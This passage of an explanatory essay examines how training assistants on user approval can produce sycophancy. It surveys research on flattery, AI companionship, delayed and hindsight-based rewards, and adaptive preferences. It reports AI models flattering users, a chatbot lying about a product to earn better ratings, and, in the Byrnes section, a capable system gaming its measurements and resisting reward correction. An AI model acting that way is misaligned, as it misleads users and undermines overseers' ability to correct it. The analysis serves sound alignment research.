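A simplified example shows how an extra reward can have this effect even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 3 points lower on users' ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.2, so training favours flattery even though the main reward still has more than twice the weight of the ratings.

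OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward and was unlikely to expose the reward's faults. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

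The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up data in particular. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed. It also did not measure harm to users' well-being. Quick reactions from users also helped reveal the problem, since the company monitored feedback over the weekend. A person who complains after two days can draw on many answers, while a thumbs-up usually concerns only one. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback.

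### Clicks, return visits and stated preferences

A similar problem had arisen earlier with recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in people's feeds. According to Denton and colleagues, early systems optimised aggressively for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms later recognised that these signals often diverge from users' longer-term interests, and many began to optimise for "long-term value" instead.

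In practice, long-term value has mostly meant that people keep coming back. This covers a longer period but still measures engagement. A person who scrolls until two in the morning and wishes they didn't still scores well by this measure. Denton and colleagues warn that focusing on return visits can fail to address problems such as addiction and weakened relationships, or even make them worse.

Some platforms have tried to measure well-being by asking users directly. A person may be unable to resist reading a furious argument between strangers, but say afterwards that they would rather not see such arguments. Ranking by their answers instead of their clicks would show them fewer. However, people can also answer immediately and without much thought, so a better question does not guarantee that the answer reflects their longer-term interests. Denton and colleagues regard optimising feeds for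 long-term well-being as an unsolved problem.

Chat assistants can have the same problem. Lambert and colleagues list several behavioural signals that developers might use as proxies, including how long someone views a page, whether they close the tab and whether they repeat a question. Each signal is ambiguous. For example, a person may spend an hour with an assistant because it is useful or entertaining, or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

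### Flattery and quarrels

Personal quarrels are a good test of whether people prefer answers that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 language models take a user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

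The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one version of GPT‑4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

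After talking to the agreeable chatbot, participants rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than participants who had talked to the critical one. Their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour was 0.49 points lower. Yet they rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

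In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Participants in the study also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received critical replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreeable ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less, but did not significantly weaken its influence on their judgement. Some participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective or honest.

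If a developer used these ratings as a reward, training would favour the answers that made people less willing to make amends. Even a 9 per cent difference could matter, because RLHF can turn a modest preference into near-constant behaviour, as the example with the two replies showed.

It is less clear how much harm the agreeable answers did. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. For the live conversations, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. People tended to take neutral replies as agreement, so the study had no neutral chatbot, and its results combine the effects of approval and condemnation. Above all, Cheng and colleagues measured beliefs, ratings and intentions, not well-being or what later happened to the relationships.

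### Four weeks with a friendly model

Other researchers have followed people for longer and measured their well-being. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

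The researchers made five versions of the model Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and expressed interest in building a relationship. The coldest were formal and avoided anything personal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version, to conversations about either personal matters or British politics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

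The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | 0.2 points, no clear difference | No clear change |
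| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points | Fell for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| How positive they felt after a conversation | 2.5 points | The boost from relationship-seeking versions faded |

The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagingness shrank, as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences from single conversations, which developers commonly use in training, overestimate how much people will like a friendly manner in the long run.

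Even so, the relationship-seeking models led by 4 points at the end. A developer who waited four weeks and asked the same question would still choose them, though less confidently. Asking about helpfulness would have been more useful than waiting. From the first session on, participants did not find the friendly models more helpful than the formal ones, so a reward based on helpfulness ratings would have done little to favor friendliness.

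Participants' attachment to the AI grew as its appeal faded. Those who had used relationship-seeking models expressed a 5.8-point stronger wish for future AI companionship. About 23 per cent of participants came to like the AI less but felt sadder when conversations ended, a gap like the one between liking and wanting in Berridge's animals. The researchers estimated that this pattern would appear in one additional person for every 23 who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding models, or one for every 11 if people also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

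Kirk and colleagues assessed psychosocial health with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The relationship-seeking models had no discernible benefit over the others. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the margins of error rule out all but small effects in either direction. Discussing personal matters left people slightly worse off emotionally than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

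Everyone in these comparisons talked to an AI, so the comparisons don't show whether four weeks with one is better than four weeks without. The researchers also compared the participants with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Those who discussed politics every day ended up in better emotional health than those who had one conversation, while those who discussed personal matters showed no difference. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations did no direct harm but replaced something better.

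The most appealing version was moderately warm. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly cooler on the same scale, and the researchers found that models had become warmer since 2023. Training on quick preferences could have caused this trend, but the trend alone doesn't show that it did.

Shorter studies also find that people's reactions change with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model once a day for five days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations or survey answers, and others used a model with no information about them. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than this personal information did. A rating of the first conversation alone would have missed these changes. The study measured attitudes, disclosure and willingness to take advice, so it provides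 little evidence about well-being.

### Advice that people follow

Acting on advice is also poor evidence that the advice is good, though it might show that people value it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 people from a representative British sample talked to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75 per cent of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The figure stayed above 60 per cent even for advice on high-stakes decisions.

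The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into a single score. Both conversations raised well-being immediately afterwards, but talking about hobbies raised it slightly more than discussing a personal problem. By the follow-up, the groups' scores no longer differed. The groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they had followed made them feel better.

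People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of suggestions about hobbies. People who act on advice may simply be more motivated to improve their lives, or more inclined to report improvement. The study therefore gives no reason to treat compliance as a sign that personal advice works.

The trial gives only limited grounds for calling the advice useless. A single conversation would have to help a great deal to change someone's general well-being weeks later, and a person who arranged a medical check-up might benefit only after the study had ended. The trial also lacked a group that did not talk to an AI at all, and it filtered out potentially harmful replies. People also do not accept all of a model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues mention an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with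 poor reasons.

Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and slightly improved well-being at follow-up. Even then, people who received advice did no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. According to the MIT Media Lab, participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. These outcomes are closer to well-being than a rating of an answer is.

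People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, as Fortune (2025) reported from the study's abstract. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so longer chats may be a cause of loneliness or a result of it. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, cautioned against reading too much into the link.

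### Where approval and benefit agree

Some experiments have found that talking to an AI benefits people. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot reported greater happiness than those who wrote about the same topics in a journal. Participants gave these ratings just after the sessions, so the ratings measure momentary satisfaction and don't show how long the benefit lasts.

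There is also evidence that AI can relieve loneliness. Denton and colleagues cite *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, and add that AI companions can improve several aspects of long-term well-being, particularly for people who already have some social contacts.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a mental-health app called Flourish in a semester-long randomised trial. Loneliness fell in both groups, but significantly faster among people who had been offered the app. Their positive feelings, such as calm and vigour, also improved, but their negative feelings, such as anxiety, did not. The analysis included everyone in the app group, even people who hardly used the app. Because the trial measured well-being over months, it is stronger evidence of benefit than a high rating after a conversation.

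These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. The makers of Flourish designed it to support mental health, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared warmer and colder versions of a general model. A lonely person may benefit from having something to talk to but gain nothing more from a version that behaves like a close friend. Approval would then be a good guide to whether to offer the conversation, but not to how friendly the model should be.

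Immediate approval and benefit agree more closely in many practical tasks. Suppose a photographer asks an assistant for a program that renames 3,000 pictures by date. The photographer runs it, opens the folder and sees whether it worked, so they know the most important consequence before they rate the answer. Flattery would do little to improve the rating if the pictures had the wrong names.

This agreement depends on faults appearing quickly. A program for an online shop may pass every test and still contain a security flaw that someone exploits a year later. It also depends on what the person needs. Denton and colleagues warn that people who use AI to get round a gap in their skills can gain a false sense of competence. A student who has to learn programming might ask for the same program as the photographer and be just as pleased with it, but later fail the exam.

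## Rewarding what people judge later

A trainer could avoid the faults of quick ratings by asking people weeks or months later whether an answer helped them. The trainer would then face the credit assignment problem, because many things besides the advice affect a verdict like the shopkeeper's. The conversation may also have contained twenty replies, only one of which made a difference.

### One verdict, many causes

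Someone who opens a shop on an AI's advice can't go back and open it again on different advice. A developer therefore has to compare the later judgments of different people, whose lives also differ in ways unrelated to the advice.

Suppose candid replies raise people's later ratings by half a point on a ten-point scale, and other factors give those ratings a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The developer gives candid replies to n people chosen at random and encouraging replies to another n. The difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 2.5 × √(2/n), so the half-point effect is twice the standard error only when n reaches 200. An effect of a quarter of a point would need 800 people in each group. Random assignment is essential because people who ask for blunt advice may also plan more carefully, and the developer could mistake the effect of their planning for that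 of the advice.

Even a reliable judgement of a whole conversation does not show which reply mattered. The simplest method gives every reply in the conversation the same reward. Over many conversations, useful kinds of reply will appear more often in those that ended well, so training will eventually favour them. Until then, training will also reinforce other kinds of reply that happened to appear in those conversations.

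Anderson and colleagues point out that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. If an assistant receives 1,000 quick ratings for every judgment made after six months, and all count equally, the quick ratings will determine almost everything it learns.

### Simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the wait in *RLHS* by simulating what happens after a conversation. They argue that people who rate advice immediately have to predict its consequences, and that the advice influences their predictions. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for raising people's expectations, whether or not those expectations are met.

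Let s be the state of the world after the conversation, and z the person's state of mind, which affects what they do next. U(s, z) is the return the person can expect from then on. Liang and colleagues distinguish two averages of U:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the person's own beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a world model

A world model predicts what will happen, and here it does so without access to the conversation. The advice can still change the hindsight value by changing what the person does, but not merely by changing what they expect.

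Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, and the customer buys it, 95 per cent sure that the chatbot is right. The foresight value, which is what the customer expects when buying, is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0 on both measures. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than the honest answer if the reward is based on foresight, but a lower one if it is based on hindsight.

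Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on purchases, restaurants and online courses. In each setting, the chatbot could see a table listing the prices and eight features of three options, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, who chose an option or none. It also served as the world model, which revealed whether the choice met the customer's needs, and as the judge, which compared pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons per setting for training. For ordinary RLHF, the judge compared the conversations before learning the outcome.

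The researchers scored each decision much as in the television example, except that the score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,850 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 would score 0.54. In one set of simulations, ordinary RLHF produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, it did so less accurately, but utility still reached 0.12.

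The researchers then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

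| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one led people into far worse purchases. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better decisions, but the researchers found no significant link between ratings and decisions for the other chatbot. Hindsight training therefore made immediate ratings more informative about the quality of people's decisions.

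Training only on shopping also affected performance on other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests that includes accuracy on questions and summaries, the model's average accuracy was 0.44 originally, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. The hindsight-trained model also did better on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tend to draw false answers from models. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented information, the model scored 0.57 originally, 0.50 after ordinary RLHF and 0.58 after hindsight training, so most of the gap between the two methods came from damage done by ordinary RLHF. Sycophancy improved slightly, as the share of answers that shifted with the user's stated preferences was 0.685 in the original model and 0.667 after hindsight training.

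### From a television to a life

Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, and the chatbot had the answer in its table. The researchers gave participants a requirement that stayed the same throughout. Participants made their "later" judgement as soon as they learned one fact, without months of ownership to look back on. The shopkeeper's case is more complicated because nobody knows at the time of the conversation how many customers will come, and the shopkeeper may care about several things that conflict.

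The experiment is still relevant to life advice, because it also contains factual claims. An assistant might say that a busy street guarantees customers, or leave out how quickly the rent will use up the person's savings. Training in which raters learn the facts before they rate the advice would discourage both. The experiment provides much less evidence about advice that is accurate but unwise, such as encouraging someone to take a well-paid job that they will come to hate.

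Simulation helps with credit assignment because it allows a controlled comparison that is impossible in follow-ups with real people. A trainer can give the same simulated shopkeeper the same street, rent and weather, change only the assistant's reply, and compare the results.

However, the comparison depends on how accurate the simulated future is. If the world model wrongly predicts that most new shops succeed, an assistant can get a higher reward by persuading people to open shops, and a lie may be the best way to persuade them. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give the assistant no reason to distort what it tells people, since the conversation does not affect the world model's predictions. This is true of lies that only raise expectations, but not always of lies that change what people do.

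The simulation also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two assistants by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. If each step is a day, γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference over an endless future is 100. A simulation of one week can be wrong by up to 92, one of 180 days by up to 16, and one of 500 days by less than 1. These limits cover only what happens after the simulation stops, not any mistakes within it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages and long horizons will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

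### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want to learn from what happens to actual users. They propose that companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Companies would still use quick preferences for tasks such as programming and summarising. In the new mode, the user would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge who does what the user asks, a collaborator who thinks the problem through with them, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would give brief reasons when it disagreed, and the user could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues offer this as part of their answer to the charge of paternalism.

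Anderson and colleagues argue against trying to achieve this with instructions and buttons alone, without changing the training, because a model trained for approval would still tend to act against such instructions. They suggest three training signals, which differ greatly in cost.

One example is a user who repeatedly asks whether someone's ambiguous messages signal romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Giving the same answer for weeks can keep the user from facing the likely truth, even though no single reply deserves a penalty.

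The easiest signal to collect is a score for whether a single reply has features that psychologists associate with well-being. A judge could check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider the other person's point of view, and offers sympathy without endorsing the user's interpretation. These scores are available immediately, but someone has to establish that the features lead to better outcomes.

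A value model provides a signal that takes more resources to produce. It uses part of a conversation to predict how the conversation will turn out for the user. A change in this prediction can serve as a reward for the latest reply. Training the value model requires recorded outcomes from earlier conversations.

The signal that is hardest to collect comes from comparing whole conversations by their results. Training would favour a conversation that left the user with less regret or greater clarity over one that left the user wishing they had understood sooner. Developers don't have to identify the decisive reply, but they have to wait for each outcome. Even if they choose a signal that is easier to collect, they still need some real outcomes to validate the scores and train the value model.

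### Spreading a late reward

A value model can make learning faster, but it could also replace the user's verdict with its own prediction. Potential-based shaping, a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999, prevents this. It adds to each reward the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the situation before a step and s′ is the situation after it. The potential Φ can be any estimate of how promising a situation is, such as the value model's prediction. Φ must be 0 when the episode ends.

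Suppose two conversations begin with the same request and have three replies each, and γ is 1. The user gives the only original reward, a verdict from 0 to 10, some weeks after the last reply. At the start, the value model predicts a verdict of 5.

| Conversation | Prediction after reply 1 | Prediction after reply 2 | User's verdict | Rewards for the three replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
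| Candid | 4 | 7 | 8 | −1, 3, 1 | 3 |
| Flattering | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1, 2, −5 | −2 |

The last reward in each row is the verdict minus the previous prediction. In the flattering conversation, that prediction was 5 points too high, and the final reward of −5 corrects for it. The totals differ by 5 points, just as the verdicts do, because the intermediate predictions cancel and both conversations had the same starting prediction. The best policy for maximising the total is therefore the same as before, but the assistant now receives some guidance after each reply.

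The guarantee depends on the final verdict. If the developer stops collecting verdicts and rewards only changes in the prediction, the flattering conversation earns 3 points by the end of its second reply and keeps them. The value model then becomes another proxy, and training will favour replies that raise its prediction. Anderson and colleagues similarly say that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specifying the goal. If the follow-up question is the wrong one, shaping will only help the assistant learn the wrong behaviour faster.

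### Asking people again

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users about a conversation's outcome days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after checking that the answers measure what they should. Larger studies could use questionnaires that psychologists have already tested, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

Critics can object that the answers would be few, biased and hard to compare across kinds of problem, and that collecting them could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and repeat visits, which also shapes people's lives, without anyone checking the results. They ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible and protect privacy.

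The present arrangement is not neutral, but that does not make follow-up answers more accurate, and voluntary participation can make the bias worse. Suppose 1,000 people follow the same advice, which works for 700 of them and fails for 300. If 20 per cent of the satisfied people answer the follow-up but only 5 per cent of the others do, the developer receives 140 good reports and 15 bad ones, so the advice appears to work about 90 per cent of the time.

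Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate their chatbot conversations on any of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. The extension then looks for an email on the same topic. If more than half of the different words in the email and conversation combined appear in both, it asks whether the person would now change the rating. Browsing records from between the two questions stay on the person's computer unless they agree to share them.

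Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32. Some had tried the advice or checked it against other sources. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

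The drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence. The researchers tested five kinds of rating, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result by luck alone would be about 23 per cent. Most of the conversations were about homework. The repeated questions also made one participant more critical of the chatbot's praise, so the follow-up itself may have changed some judgements.

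The second rating can also come too early. In the researchers' example of a planned holiday, a booking confirmation email prompts the rating, when the traveller has acted on the advice but has not yet seen the hotel. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so their study shows only that researchers can collect later judgements and that these sometimes differ from the first ones.

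### Regret as a shortfall

Another line of research uses the word "regret" for something that a trainer can calculate without waiting. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, define it as

regret = V*(s) − Q(s, a)

V*(s) is the best expected return from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a and continuing as the model in question would. Regret here means how far Q(s, a) falls short of V*(s), not a feeling. Kim and colleagues argue that people already think this way when they compare two unfinished answers, imagining where each is heading and what its writer could have done instead.

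This definition of regret has one advantage over a shopkeeper's verdict, because it is based on what one could expect at the time. Suppose the best possible advice has an expected return of 6. The candid reply achieves this, so its regret is 0, while the encouraging reply has an expected return of 2 and a regret of 4. If a flood then ruins a well-planned shop, the candid reply still has a regret of 0, although the shopkeeper may be miserable.

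In practice, nobody knows the best possible return from a piece of advice, so Kim and colleagues estimate the shortfall from the probabilities that different models give to the words of an answer, including the words that follow the step in question. Their method often did better than a standard way of training on comparisons. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it won 36.6 per cent of comparisons on a length-adjusted chat test scored by an AI judge, against 23.9 per cent for the standard method. On a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, it raised the score from 77.3 to 80.5 per cent. These results support the method as a way of learning from comparisons, but they provide no evidence that people later regret the answers less.

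### The cost of one message too many

Oralytics is a mobile health app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an hour before the user normally brushes, an algorithm decides whether to send a message. A message may help at the time, but too many can annoy people or teach them to ignore the app. Oralytics handles this delayed harm without simulating the future or waiting for people to judge the results.

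The algorithm considers only the immediate reward of each decision. A method that also learned how each message affected all later ones would need more data than a small, noisy study could supply. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore put an estimate of the later harm into the immediate reward:

R = Q − C

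Q measures the quality of the next brushing. It is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is the cost of sending a message, and is 0 if the algorithm sends none. Otherwise,

C = ξ₁ × [recent brushing above 111 and recent messages above 0.5] + ξ₂ × [recent messages above 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. "Recent brushing" is the average brushing quality over the past 14 occasions (one week), and "recent messages" is roughly the share of those occasions on which the user received a message. Both averages give more weight to the latest occasions. Trella and colleagues planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ (xi) to 100.

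Suppose a user has been brushing well and has received messages on about 60 per cent of recent occasions. Another message would raise the next brushing from 110 to 120 seconds, but sending it incurs a penalty of 100. The reward is 20 with the message and 110 without it, so the algorithm learns not to send it. If a user averages only 60 seconds and has received messages equally often, neither condition for a penalty holds. A message that raises that user's next brushing from 40 to 70 seconds then earns a reward of 70 instead of 40. If messages reach 90 per cent of occasions, the penalty rises to 100 for the poor brusher and 200 for the good one.

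The theory of reinforcement learning explains what the cost stands for. An ideal algorithm would send a message only if the gain in the next brushing exceeded the loss in later ones:

E[Q | message] − E[Q | none] > E[V(s′) | none] − E[V(s′) | message]

V(s′) is the value of the user's situation after the decision, including how receptive they still are. The algorithm cannot estimate the right-hand side, so it uses C instead. Trella and colleagues call C a crude proxy, and they judge the algorithm by the total quality of brushing, not by R.

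The researchers tested the design on simulated users before the trial. A penalty of zero gave the worst results in all three versions of the simulation, both for the average user and for users who brushed less. But they had made the simulated users lose interest under the same conditions that trigger the penalty. They also had no data on how people respond to the messages, so they had to assume the size of the effect. The simulations therefore show that the penalty works if the experts are right about when people tire of messages, but they can't test that assumption.

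*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the algorithm's use in a registered trial. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each taking part for 70 days. Everyone received the app, so the trial had no comparison group to show how people would have brushed without it.

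A developer could penalize a chat assistant in a similar way, for example for reassuring a user a tenth time about the same ambiguous message. The developer wouldn't have to follow up with each user, but experts would have to know which habits do harm and roughly how much. They know more about this for toothbrushing reminders than for relationship advice.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They object to rewards based on "prejudgement", in which an expert approves an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from events in the world. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and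 a language tutor's could depend on exam results.

People's reports can be grounded too. Someone who says a cake was tasty reports a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe predicts one. By this standard, the shopkeeper's verdict after six months is grounded, but the thumbs-up on the day of the conversation is not.

Silver and Sutton recognise that no single measurement will suit every user's goals, so they suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It would take in the system's interactions with the user and the world, and combine the relevant measurements into one number for the system to learn from. The user could also say from time to time how satisfied they were, and training would adjust the reward function to increase that satisfaction, which would be the overall goal.

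Suppose a user asks for help getting fitter, and the assistant initially earns 1 point for every 1,000 steps the user walks and 1 for every hour the user sleeps. It persuades the user to walk 20,000 steps a day, which earns 20 points but gives the user a sore knee. After a month the user complains, and the reward function is changed so that steps beyond 8,000 earn fewer points. The assistant can learn from the daily measurements, while the user's monthly judgements are used to correct how those measurements are rewarded. This eases the credit assignment problem because a few considered judgements can guide a lot of learning.

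Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system or neglects long-term well-being. They expect trial and error to correct many bad reward functions before those functions do serious damage, but say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, thinks this plan would fail for very capable systems. Adjusting the reward function helps only if some available combination of measurements is safe to maximise, and Byrnes argues that none is. A powerful system that optimised only a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could improve those measurements by forcing the user to exercise. If it were also penalised for signs of distress, it could avoid the penalty by suppressing those signs.

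Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting the reward. Today, developers fix a badly behaved system by changing its reward or training and trying again. A system that plans well enough would foresee such changes and treat them as an obstacle to its goals, so it might behave well until nobody could stop it.

The objection is weak for the toothbrushing app, which can only choose whether to send a message, but it becomes stronger as a system gains more ways to affect its measurements and the people who supervise it. Silver and Sutton's hope of gradual correction depends on people noticing the harm in time and on the system not interfering with their ability to correct it. They offer no method for preventing such interference. Byrnes does not prove that every possible reward function is dangerous. He believes a safe one probably exists but says nobody has found it yet.

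A shorter horizon would reduce the danger. An assistant rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour would gain little from an elaborate scheme to control the user. But as Byrnes points out, it would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, which it would need to give advice about a career or a marriage.

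## When the system can change what satisfies people

An assistant that earns its reward from people's later satisfaction can earn more by improving their lives. It can also earn more by lowering their standards, or by influencing how they answer when someone asks. A small model separates these routes:

satisfaction = outcome − aspiration

Suppose a person's job scores 6 out of 10 on the things they care about, and they aspire to an 8. Their satisfaction, the score minus the aspiration, is −2. If an assistant helps them improve the job to 7, satisfaction rises to −1. If it persuades them to aspire to only 4, satisfaction rises to +2, though the job is no better. A reward based on satisfaction alone would be 3 points higher for the persuasion than for the improvement.

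The person's report includes another term, because the way someone asks a question can shift the answer. If the assistant cheers the person up just before asking, and this adds 5 points, the person reports +3 even though their job and aspiration haven't changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people preferred a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its death rate, although both figures gave the same information.

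A developer can guard against a distorted report by having someone else ask the question. A lowered aspiration is much harder to detect, because the person sincerely reports +2 and may know every relevant fact about the job. Lowering an aspiration also isn't always harmful. A violinist who loses the use of one hand may be better off no longer judging life by concert performances. Satisfaction could rise from −2 to +2 in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the number which change was good for the person.

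### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster named it after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare consists of satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it cannot reach them, so its opinion is a poor reason for giving them to someone else.

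Elster also objects that wants give no guidance if they adapt without limit, because they will then fit whatever anyone does. Suppose the aspiration in the model above always settles 2 points below the outcome. Satisfaction is then +2 whether the job is rated 6 or 3, so it gives no reason to prefer the better job.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adaptive preferences. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster describes them as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable, and his account doesn't rely on an objective idea of well-being. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, states the objection as a lack of autonomy. A Buddhist who deliberately trains away a desire differs in this respect from the fox in the fable of the sour grapes.

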